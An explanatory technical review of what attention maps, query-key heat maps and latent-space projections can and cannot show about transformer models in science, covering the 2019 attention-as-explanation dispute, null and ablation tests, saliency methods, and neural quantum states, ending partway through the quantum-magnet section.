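# What attention maps and latent-space plots reveal about scientific machine-learning models

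## What the plots show and what would make them evidence

Scientific machine learning applies neural networks and other learned models to problems in physics, chemistry, biology and engineering. Often the network replaces a slow calculation. A neural operator, for example, learns from many solved cases of an equation, such as fluid flow around obstacles of different shapes, and then solves a new case in a single pass, where a conventional solver would need many small steps. Other networks sort particle collisions by type, predict the properties of materials or model which genes are active in a cell. Many of these networks are transformers, an architecture first developed for language processing. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reviews the spread of transformers into fluid dynamics, materials, earth science and nuclear science. It argues that a model used in such work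 should respect conservation laws, stay numerically stable and be open to interpretation, as well as being accurate on test data.

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, divide that last demand into interpretability and explainability. They define interpretability as the ability to follow how a model gets from input to output, and explainability as the ability to connect that process to existing knowledge of the subject. They write that physicists have learned a good deal with machine learning, but they answer "not yet" to the question of whether explainable models have taught particle physics anything new.

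Papers in these fields still often print pictures of a trained network's internals next to its accuracy results. What such a picture can show depends on the quantity plotted, and in a transformer, one short computation produces most of these quantities.

### One attention head, step by step

A transformer takes in a list of items, such as words in a sentence, particles in a collision or points on a grid. It represents each item by a vector, called the item's embedding. An attention head is the part of the network that moves information between items. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer and the standard version of the attention head.

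Write $x_i$ for the embedding of item $i$, as a row of numbers. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$, a key $k_i = x_i W_K$ and a value $v_i = x_i W_V$. It then compares the query of item $i$ with the key of every item $j$ by a dot product, and divides by the square root of the key's length $d_k$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The division is there because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would leave the next step with gradients too small to train on. That next step is the softmax, which turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one:

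$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

The output for item $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. In matrix form the whole head is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

A fourth learned matrix, $W_O$, maps the result back to the embedding's width. The network adds this output to $x_i$ and passes the sum through another nonlinear step. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and the network stacks these layers.

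Suppose an item has the query (2, 1) and there are two keys, (1, 1) and (1, −1). The dot products are 3 and 1. Dividing by √2 gives 2.12 and 0.71, and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.80 and 0.20. The attention output for the item is then 0.80 times the first value plus 0.20 times the second.

### What a paper can plot

Each stage of this computation can be plotted. The queries, keys and values are tables with a row per item and a column per coordinate, and authors usually draw them as heat maps. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ form a square table, the attention map, which shows how much of every other item's value each item takes in. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads yields 144 such maps for every input, so someone has to select some of them or average them. Mondal and Jagtap describe a tool by Vig that shows one head up close, all heads at once, or the individual query and key coordinates.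 They also describe two ways of combining maps across layers. Attention rollout multiplies the maps of successive layers together, while attention flow treats the network as a system of pipes and computes how much can get through from each input.

The other kind of picture shows latent space, the space of the network's internal vectors. These vectors may have hundreds of coordinates, so a plot on a page has to reduce them to two.

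- PCA (principal component analysis) finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and uses the two as axes. It is linear, so the picture is a plain shadow of the original cloud, and the share of the variance that the two axes capture is a measure of how much the shadow leaves out.
- t-SNE turns distances into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then shifts points around on the page until the probabilities there match as well as they can.
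- UMAP builds a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours and looks for a flat layout of that graph.

Both t-SNE and UMAP favour near neighbours at the expense of larger distances, so the gaps between clusters can mislead.

When the vectors come from successive moments of a physical system, joining them in order gives a latent trajectory.

### Why query and key plots have no unique reading

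The same attention head can have infinitely many different heat maps of its queries and keys. These heat maps are therefore the hardest plots to draw any conclusion from, even though they look like the most direct view of the head.

Take any invertible matrix $M$ of the right size. Replace $W_Q$ by $W_Q M$, and replace $W_K$ by $W_K M^{-\top}$, where $M^{-\top}$ is the inverse transpose of $M$. The new dot product is

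$$(x_i W_Q M)(x_j W_K M^{-\top})^\top = x_i W_Q\, M M^{-1}\, W_K^\top x_j^\top = q_i \cdot k_j$$

The two changes cancel, so every score, attention weight and prediction stays the same. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) gives the rule for heads that also add constant bias terms to queries and keys. The biases change along with the matrices, and the scores are again unchanged.

With $M = \text{diag}(10, 0.1)$, which multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, the query (2, 1) becomes (20, 0.1). The keys change by the inverse factors and become (0.1, 10) and (0.1, −10). The dot products are still 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1, but the heat maps look very different. The query's first coordinate was twice its second and is now 200 times its second, so a reader would conclude that this head works mainly with coordinate one. The heat map of the keys would suggest coordinate two.

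PCA does not prevent this. If the keys originally varied equally and independently along both coordinates, the second coordinate now carries 99.99% of their variance, and their plot is nearly a line. The queries lie nearly along the other axis. A reader could interpret the two networks' plots quite differently, even though the networks compute the same function.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem about ordinary attention that holds for all but exceptional weights. Two sets of weights produce the same multi-head attention function only if they differ by an invertible matrix of this kind in each head, a similar one for the values, and the order of the heads. With 64 coordinates per head, $M$ alone has 4,096 free entries. The order of the heads matters for captions, since "head 3" in one training run need not correspond to head 3 in the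 next. Training settles on one version of the weights, but which one depends heavily on the random starting point and the optimiser.

Rotary position encoding, now common in language models, restricts the choice of $M$. It groups the coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the item's position, so that scores depend on how far apart two items are. The rotation sits between the query and key matrices, so $M$ cancels only if it commutes with the rotation, meaning that the two can be applied in either order with the same result. Tran and colleagues prove that this leaves one rotation and one rescaling for each pair of coordinates, or 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. The matrix diag(10, 0.1) no longer cancels if its two coordinates form a pair, because it stretches one more than the other. Multiplying both query coordinates in a pair by 10 and dividing both key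 coordinates by 10 still leaves the scores unchanged, and the factor can differ from pair to pair. A heat map of queries can therefore still exaggerate some pairs and hide others. The older sinusoidal encoding adds position to the input before the head processes it, which leaves all 4,096 numbers free.

Multiplying $W_V$ by an invertible matrix and $W_O$ by its inverse on the other side also leaves the head's output unchanged. Rotary encoding does not act on the values, so it does not restrict this freedom; *GaugeQuant* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, uses the rotations it allows. Gradients do not avoid the problem either. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that scaling a head's queries up and its keys down scales their gradients in opposite directions, so a ranking of heads by gradient size can change while the function stays fixed.

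The attention map comes through all of this unchanged, apart from the numbering of heads. Raw scores nearly do, except that adding a constant to a whole row of scores has no effect after the softmax, so only differences within a row mean anything. That is a good reason to print the map and leave the queries and keys out. (The coordinates of latent spaces are not unique either, which becomes a problem for latent trajectories.)

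### Why a large weight need not mean a large contribution

An attention map has a definite meaning, but a narrower one than caption writers tend to assume. A weight is the share of a value vector that the model passes on, and value vectors differ in length. Suppose an item gives weight 0.9 to a value vector of length 0.1, and weight 0.1 to another of length 5. Their contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.5, so the second contributes more than five times as much as the first, even though it has one ninth of the weight and appears paler on the map.

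*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured how much this matters in the language model BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. It calculated each token's contribution by multiplying its value by the output matrix, so that the freedom just described does not affect the length of the result, and then multiplying that length by the attention weight. Ordinary attention maps gave a lot of weight to punctuation and to the separator token, a marker that BERT's input format puts at the end of each paragraph, but these tokens contributed very little. Higher weights on the separator tended to go with shorter lengths (rank correlation −0.69), while weight and length were almost unrelated for ordinary words (−0.06).

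This explains an earlier result. Clark and colleagues had found that changing the attention weights on the separator made no difference to BERT's guesses at missing words, even though the separator received the most attention of any token. The weights in a row must sum to one, so a head cannot be switched off by setting them all to zero, but putting a large weight on a very short vector has almost the same effect. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that BERT discounts common words by giving them short vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight, so the attention maps did not show this learned behaviour.

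Vector lengths also have limits, since two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Ranking items by any single number has a more basic problem. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that an attention head computes an average. Leaving position aside, an input of ten identical items gives the same average as an input of one, whereas a score that adds up over items would be ten times larger. The paper uses this to prove that simple transformers cannot represent additive scores except in trivial cases. It proposes two numbers per item, one for the item's effect on its own and one for its influence when other items are present, and an attention map can at best give information about the second.

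### Plausible, faithful, or merely complete

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they call confusing the two dangerous. This confusion is especially tempting in science because the reader already knows the right answer. Any chemist will find an attention map plausible if it links bonded atoms, whatever the network did with those links. Gambhir and colleagues make the same point about feature rankings in physics, arguing that a model's reliance on the expected inputs confirms that it is consistent with expectations, but not that it is correct.

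Many published plots are not designed to have either property. If a plot's caption would still be true had the model learned something else, the plot merely makes the paper more complete. For example, "Attention weights of layer 2, head 1, for one test sample" would be just as true of a network trained on scrambled labels. By contrast, "Head 1 links bonded atoms, and the error in bond energy doubles without it" would be false of most other networks, so it gives information about this one.

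A complete attention map can expose a bug, such as a mask that fails to block future time steps. But in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask that claims about a model's insides be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Of the four families of methods they compare, only attention fails all three criteria. They draw on Leavitt and Morcos's argument that attention heat maps often serve as "descriptive aids", which help intuition but come with no falsifiable claim. Their verdict on attention seems fair as a description of usual practice, but too harsh if it covers every attention map, since an author can attach a falsifiable claim to a map and test it.

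### Four tests

A null comparison means making the same plot where the claimed structure cannot exist, for instance with an untrained network or random data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025, makes the fullest case for it. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Some brain regions appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis tested many small volumes without correcting for the number of tests and some passed by chance.

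The paper gathers similar results for neural networks. Highlighted-pixel maps can stay visually convincing after someone has randomised the network's weights, and a popular method for extracting readable features finds them in transformers that have had no training. The suggested remedy starts with a hypothesis test. Pick a number $T$ that measures how strong the pattern is, compute it for the trained network, and compute it again by the same procedure for $B$ randomised copies. The p-value is

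$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T \text{ at least as large}}{B + 1}$$

Twenty copies are enough for a smallest possible value of 1/21, or about 0.048.

The test has been applied to BERT using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property off the internal vectors. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes predicted whether a sentence was positive or negative well above chance from every layer of the trained model. Compared with 100 randomised copies, however, no layer stood out at the conventional significance threshold, though later layers showed an upward trend. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers stood out. Probes can do well on an untrained network because it still passes along which words went in, and the probe can learn the rest by itself. Shuffled labels, a single re-randomised layer and a half-trained checkpoint each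 rule out a different explanation, so a paper should name the null it used.

Incremental value is how much a quantity read from the model improves a prediction beyond what simple statistics of the data give. Suppose attention weights identify interacting pairs of items with an AUROC of 0.70. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random true case above a random false one; 0.5 is guessing.) If correlation in the data reaches 0.72 on its own, and combining it with the weights also gives 0.72, the weights have no incremental value.

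*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* revisits earlier work that used probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from the internal vectors of language models. That work took the result as a sign that the models contain something like a map of the world. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, the input embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, before any attention head had acted. Passing the embeddings through randomised layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the gap was statistically clear by the end of the network. The model's vectors therefore do contain geographic information, and the trained layers add to it, but most of what the probe picks up was already present in the input embeddings.

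Ablation removes or disables part of a model to see whether the output changes. It is necessary because a network can contain information it doesn't use. In an example from Gambhir and colleagues, a probe may recover the mass of a jet (a spray of particles from a collision) from the inner layer of a jet classifier, but this does not show that the classifier uses the mass. An ablation that leaves the output unchanged can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network with an input of 0 or 1, two units that both copy it, and an output of 1 if either unit is at 1. If one unit is set to 0, the output is still correct because the other unit suffices. A researcher who removed the units one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Forcing a unit to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that the unit is connected to it. Large networks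 have many redundant paths, so an unchanged output after removing an attention head is weak evidence that the head does nothing.

Lee and colleagues consider prediction on new data the strongest test. They give the example of a translation model with a neuron that pushes it towards masculine words. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron might stand for "doctor" or for "male", and no plot of that data can separate the two readings. The readings predict different behaviour for a woman who is a doctor, so testing the model on one such sentence decides between them. Scientists can do the same by using a plot to predict how the model will behave on a molecule, a temperature range or a species outside the data behind the plot, and then checking. Gambhir and colleagues add that researchers should decide beforehand which result would lower their trust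 in the model, much as experimenters blind their analyses. If no result would change any decision, they suggest asking why anyone needed the interpretation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats beating a random network as a weak test. It is more concerned that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, so that more data will not show which is right. The freedom in queries and keys is a small, exact example of this. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which behaviour it covers and which kinds of explanation they considered, then report how well the best one fits and how uncertain it is. If several fit, they would report all of them. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. That exemption can reasonably cover a heat map in a supplementary figure, provided the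 main text does not cite it as a finding.

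## Text classifiers: the dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019 three papers tested whether a text classifier's attention weights explain its decisions. Papers on attention maps still cite them, although the models tested were older and simpler than transformers.

### One weight per word

Most of the classifiers had three parts. An encoder turned the $T$ words of a text into vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$. It was usually a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text both forwards and backwards, so each word's vector can contain information from every other word. An attention layer then gave each vector one weight $\alpha_t$, with the weights summing to one, and an output layer made the prediction from the weighted sum. For a yes-or-no question the last step is

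$$\hat{y} = \sigma\left(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\right) = \sigma\left(\sum_t \alpha_t\, (\theta \cdot h_t)\right)$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A text therefore has a single attention map with one weight per word, and it is tempting to read the highlighted words as the reasons for the decision.

The right-hand form shows how this can go wrong. Each position has its own score, $\theta \cdot h_t$, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of these scores. Suppose the encoder has spread the evidence in a negative film review so evenly that every position scores about −4.6. Any set of attention weights then gives a prediction of $\sigma(-4.6) \approx 0.01$, so the map could highlight any word without changing the prediction.

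### Does a large weight mark an important word?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such models on seven classification tasks, including film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug side effects and hospital discharge summaries. They also trained models to answer questions and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each text, they compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how much the output changes when the word's input changes slightly, with attention held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

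With a BiLSTM encoder, the average agreement between attention and gradients was about 0.37 on IMDB film reviews. Across the seven classification tasks, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 and was lowest for sorting newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey. With an encoder that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the BiLSTM mixes information from different words. The attention layer weights a vector that may carry information from the whole text, but the heat map assigns that weight to a single word.

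Agreement with gradients is a debatable standard. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reviews the dispute and cites an objection by Neely and colleagues that the comparison assumes one of the measures is nearly ideal. Neely and colleagues found little correlation among a range of importance measures. Jain and Wallace had already accepted that gradients are not the ground truth, but they noted that gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either, by 0.2 or more on average.

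Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weights more directly. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and ran the output layer again. They were testing only whether attention ranks the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, so they did not treat the mixing of words before that layer as a failure of attention. Their main models gave weights to whole sentences and sorted questions into ten topics or reviews into five or ten ratings.

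Removing the largest attention weight usually moved the output more than removing a random one. But it changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset, even though these models typically weighed ten or fewer sentences. This is probably partly because several sentences in a text may each be enough to identify its topic, for example in a question about sport.

Serrano and Smith then removed items until the decision changed, either in order of attention weight or in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order in at least 1.6 times as many texts as it needed more. In models with no encoder, decisions changed after far fewer removals, and the attention order worked about as well as the gradient order, or better. So both papers found that attention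 weights are a better guide to importance when each vector stands for one word.

### Different attention, same prediction

In the second experiment, which gave their paper its title, Jain and Wallace first shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small, even when one word had received a large share of the attention.

For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the weights are identical and 0.69, its maximum, when the two sets put no weight on the same words. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weight was concentrated on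 the word "waste" and the alternative weight on "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both.

Diabetes was an exception. When the model predicted from a discharge summary that a patient had the disease, changing the attention changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words in these summaries were near-certain signs of diabetes, so the prediction could not be based on other words.

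Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to this search. The average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so 179 weights feed into one number. Requiring the weights to sum to one and the prediction to stay fixed still leaves 177 degrees of freedom, and the search started afresh for each text, so its success was unsurprising. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

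Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection was that no model had produced Jain and Wallace's alternative weights. In a trained classifier, the attention layer calculates its weights from the encoder's vectors, and the two parts learn together. Jain and Wallace had broken that link by replacing the calculated weights with their own.

Altering attention weights after training and retraining the model test different claims. Altering the weights shows whether the output depends on them, given the vectors that the encoder has already computed. If it doesn't, then the claim that "the model called this review negative because it attended to 'waste'" is poorly supported, regardless of where the alternative weights came from. Retraining tests whether any equally accurate model would have to attend to the same words. To refute that claim, one set of parameters must produce different attention on all the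 texts, including unseen ones, and still predict well. A scientist who reads an attention map as a discovery about molecules or genes is usually making this second claim.

### Four further tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested a uniform baseline, a model forced to give every word the same weight. On two tasks, sorting news articles and sorting newsgroup posts, it lost less than 0.01 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. They dropped both tasks, commenting that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film-review sentences, as a borderline case.

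Next they retrained the ordinary model from eight random starting points. The attention maps changed little on SST, but for patients without diabetes, changing the starting point alone produced very different maps. The large differences that Jain and Wallace had found for these patients were therefore less striking than they looked.

The third test was the retrained adversary. For each text it minimised

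$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the new model and $b$ the original. The first term is the distance between their predictions, the second is a measure of how far apart their attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes the weights apart. On all four remaining tasks they found adversaries with an average Jensen-Shannon divergence above 0.4 and an F1 score within 0.01 of the original.

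For the last test, a diagnostic, they built a simple model that processes each word without its neighbours, and forced it to use attention weights taken from elsewhere. If the weights identify useful words, this model should do well. The table gives F1 scores for the full and word-by-word models, with the adversary trained at $\lambda = 0.001$ in both cases.

| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
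|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, ordinary attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Full model, uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Full model, adversarial attention | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word, weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word, weights from the ordinary model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
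| Word-by-word, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The IMDB column has evidence for both sides. The adversary's attention differed from the original by 0.615 on average, close to the maximum, yet the adversary was just as accurate. So, as Jain and Wallace had suspected, accuracy on this task does not determine the attention map. On diabetes the adversary lost accuracy, consistent with the exception they had noticed themselves.

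The word-by-word model did better on all four tasks with the ordinary model's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. It did worse with the adversary's weights than with uniform ones on SST and IMDB, though on anaemia the adversary's weights worked as well as the ordinary model's. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that trained attention contains information about which words matter.

That conclusion seems right, but it does not show that the ordinary map is faithful. The diagnostic tests whether the highlighted words are useful for the task, not whether the BiLSTM relied on them. The adversary's failure also does not show that its map misdescribes the adversary. Its encoder may have moved the evidence from "waste" into the vector at "was". Attention to "was" would then be correct for that model, though useless to one that sees each word alone.

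The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that a heat map over words is not reliable evidence of why a BiLSTM made a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that searching for alternative weights one text at a time exaggerated how freely attention can vary, and that learned weights can be informative. They also wrote that their adversarial models should give pause to anyone looking for one true, faithful interpretation in attention weights. Pruthi and colleagues later trained models that gave little attention weight to chosen words while still relying on them.

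These studies don't settle whether attention explains the predictions of other kinds of model. Chaszczewicz notes an argument by Vashishth and colleagues that attention explains more in tasks other than classifying single texts. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the early studies mostly covered encoder classifiers, not models that generate text. A transformer also mixes its inputs again in every layer, which can make it even harder to assign a weight to a single input.

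### Measuring the importance of inputs directly

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention to explain predictions. They observed that in most papers in the dispute, researchers wanted to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, usually for a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods are designed to answer that question. Researchers even judged attention by its agreement with gradients, which they could have used instead.

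Saliency methods come in several forms. Occlusion blanks out one input and measures the change in the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, back to the words. Gradient-times-input multiplies the gradient for a word by the word's own vector:

$$\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x_1, \dots, x_n) \cdot x_i$$

where $f_c$ is the output for class $c$. The multiplication is there because a gradient alone measures sensitivity, not contribution. If an output is 3 times some input and the input happens to be 0, the output is sensitive to that input but has received nothing from it. Integrated gradients handles a further problem, that gradients can shrink to almost nothing when a model is very sure of its answer. It averages the gradient over many steps between a neutral baseline and the real input.

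These methods all usually follow the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle. Some are also easy to compute, since a plain gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. Occlusion takes more computation because it runs the model again for each input it removes, and integrated gradients needs a new gradient at each step between a baseline and the actual input.

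Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that saliency methods have problems too. A text with a word blanked out may look unlike anything in the training data, so the output can change for that reason alone. Some saliency methods give unreliable results, and a list with one number per input can't fully describe a nonlinear model. They still argue that saliency methods, not attention, are the right tools for measuring input importance.

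Attention maps still have several uses. A map shows where a head gets its information, so it can help researchers study what the head does. Other researchers had already identified distinct functions for some transformer heads and had trained heads to follow the grammar of a sentence. In another study, attention trained with human supervision helped people finish a task faster. Similarly, an attention map can show whether a head in a scientific model reads from neighbouring atoms, say, or from earlier time steps, but an ablation is needed to find out whether the prediction depends on that information.

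### Why a head attends where it does

An attention map also doesn't show why a weight is large. Two recent methods are designed to find the reason from how queries and keys interact, rather than from either alone.

The first method comes from Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. Suppose a prompt lists fruits, animals and vehicles, then asks for the fruits, and one attention head attends to the fruits. In four steps, the method finds the part of the queries and keys responsible for the match.

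1. Collect many pairs of a query and a key that match in the chosen respect, here a request for fruit and the name of a fruit. Collect similar pairs that do not match, keeping everything else the same as far as possible.
2. Multiply each query by its key as an outer product, $qk^\top$, which gives a table of every query coordinate times every key coordinate. Average these tables separately for the two groups.
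3. Subtract one average from the other: $\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{no match}]$. Whatever the two groups have in common cancels.
4. Apply a singular value decomposition, which splits $\Delta C$ into paired directions, one for queries and one for keys, each with a strength. The number of pairs needed to reach 99% of the total squared strength is the estimated number of dimensions that the head uses for this feature.

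To check the method, they trained single attention heads on artificial data built from two hidden variables with known numbers of dimensions. The method recovered both numbers correctly as long as the head had enough dimensions for both variables. In one case the hidden values were the corners of a cube, and a PCA plot of the recovered part showed the cube, with queries and keys at the same corners. Swapping two keys' coordinates in the recovered directions for both variables moved all of the attention from one item to the other. When the variables needed more dimensions than the head had, the head represented them in overlapping directions and the method no longer separated them cleanly.

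They then applied it to two openly available language models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In the Llama heads that pick out items by category, each of five categories took up a single dimension. Swapping coordinates in these five dimensions moved far more attention from one category to another than swapping them in five random dimensions. It did not move all of the attention, so the heads must also use other features.

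Another set of prompts listed the object in each of nine boxes, followed by a question about which box held one of them. The heads used two or three dimensions for the order of the object-box pairs and nine or ten for the object's identity. Swapping both the order and identity information moved most of the attention.

A plain PCA plot of the queries and keys revealed the order of the boxes in its first few components, but it could not show how many dimensions the feature took up or where the head stored the object's identity. The contrastive method is also limited, because a researcher must know which feature to look for.

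It also still depends partly on the arbitrary choice of queries and keys. A change of coordinates by an invertible matrix $M$ turns $\Delta C$ into $M^\top \Delta C M^{-\top}$, which has the same rank but can have different strengths. For example, if $\Delta C$ has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), its two strengths are equal. Applying $M = \text{diag}(10, 0.1)$ changes them to about 100 and 0.02, so the 99% rule would count one dimension instead of two. The swapping experiments are therefore better evidence than the dimension counts.

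The second method, which Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic describe in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), does not have this problem. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an internal vector as a sum of a few recurring features. The autoencoder splits the head's input vectors at both positions into features that people can often label. The raw attention score is then a sum over pairs of features, one from each position, plus bias and error terms. This sum depends on the query and key matrices only through the product $W_Q W_K^\top$, which a change by $M$ does not affect.

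In one example, a text mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". The attention map shows only that heads attended to "Sally". The decomposition shows that they did so partly because that position contained a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunt names. They had to change about 3% to 10% of all heads, because later heads compensated for the ones they had disabled. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

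In another example, the model answered yes when asked whether a banana is yellow. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of certain heads changed its answer to no.

The method explains attention scores but not the final weights. The softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at every position, so a full explanation would also cover why the other positions received little weight, and the researchers still have to look for that by hand. The method also leaves some of the computation unexplained in the error terms.

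### Attention against a known answer

The early studies had no independent record of which words a model ought to use. Such a record is easier to make for images, because people can draw a box around the object a question refers to. *AnswerMap* (September 2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, used such boxes to test attention maps from Qwen3-VL-4B. It chose the layer whose attention located objects best and checked whether a point read from that layer's map fell inside the correct box.

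On RefCOCOg, a set of object descriptions, the point taken from the attention map was inside the object's box 40.0% of the time. Always guessing the centre of the image scored 40.5%. On a second set, which describes odd details in pictures, attention scored 57.2% and the centre 58.1%. When the model itself pointed to the object, it was right 94.5% of the time on RefCOCOg and 77.8% on the second set. The model could find the objects, but its attention map located them no better than guessing the centre did.

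The paper's alternative is to show the model one horizontal or vertical strip of the image at a time and ask whether the object is in it. Multiplying the row and column probabilities gives a map, which scored 67.5% and 71.3% on the same test. The researchers also took questions about text in pictures that the model had answered correctly, and greyed out the eighth of the image with the highest values on each map. This changed 53.4% of the answers for their map, 18.8% for attention and 8.2% for a random region. On questions about objects and their relations, greying out the attention region changed 3.0% of the answers, less than the 4.5% for a random region.

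*AnswerMap* attributes the failure to image positions that collect attention whatever the question, much as BERT's separator token does in text. One reason for caution is that the paper promotes a rival method, though the comparison with the image centre does not depend on that method. A whole layer's map can also hide useful heads, and earlier work found that a few specific heads do locate objects. Attention did better in the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, where its AUROC for finding the place the model itself pointed to was 0.634, compared with 0.380 in the smaller model.

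Results for other image models are mixed. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.001 between how sharply focused an attention map was and whether the answer was correct, across 3,090 examples from three model families. This contradicts the common belief that a focused map means a trustworthy answer. However, hiding the 30% of the image with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points, so the models needed information from those areas.

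*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) reports a much stronger effect for a model that uses attention to select image regions. Hiding the selected regions cut accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while hiding the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7%.

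## Quantum magnets: attention maps that no longer depend on the input

Physicists who model magnets can score a whole model without relying on human judgement, so they can test an attention map more strictly than researchers could with film reviews or photographs. Rende and Viteritti (2024), in *Are queries and keys always relevant?*, trained transformers on a standard model of a magnet and found that the trained attention maps hardly changed from one input to the next. Queries and keys are there to make attention depend on the input, so this network seemed not to need them. A network trained without them did equally well.

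### A neural network as a quantum state

In a simple model of a magnet, each point on a grid has a spin that is either up or down when measured. A quantum state assigns a complex number, the amplitude, to every arrangement of ups and downs. The squared size of the amplitude gives the relative probability of finding that arrangement. A 6×6 grid has about 69 billion arrangements, and a 10×10 grid has about 10³⁰, too many to list. In 2017 Carleo and Troyer proposed using a neural network that takes in one arrangement and calculates its amplitude on demand. Rende and Viteritti used a transformer whose items are patches of 2×2 spins, so a 6×6 grid gives it nine items.

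The aim is to find the ground state, the state with the lowest energy. Training needs no dataset. The program draws arrangements with the probabilities that the network currently gives them, estimates the energy from this sample and adjusts the network to lower it. The energy can also serve as a score because of the variational principle, which says that no state has less energy than the ground state:

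$$E_\theta = \frac{\langle \Psi_\theta | \hat H | \Psi_\theta \rangle}{\langle \Psi_\theta | \Psi_\theta \rangle} \ge E_0$$

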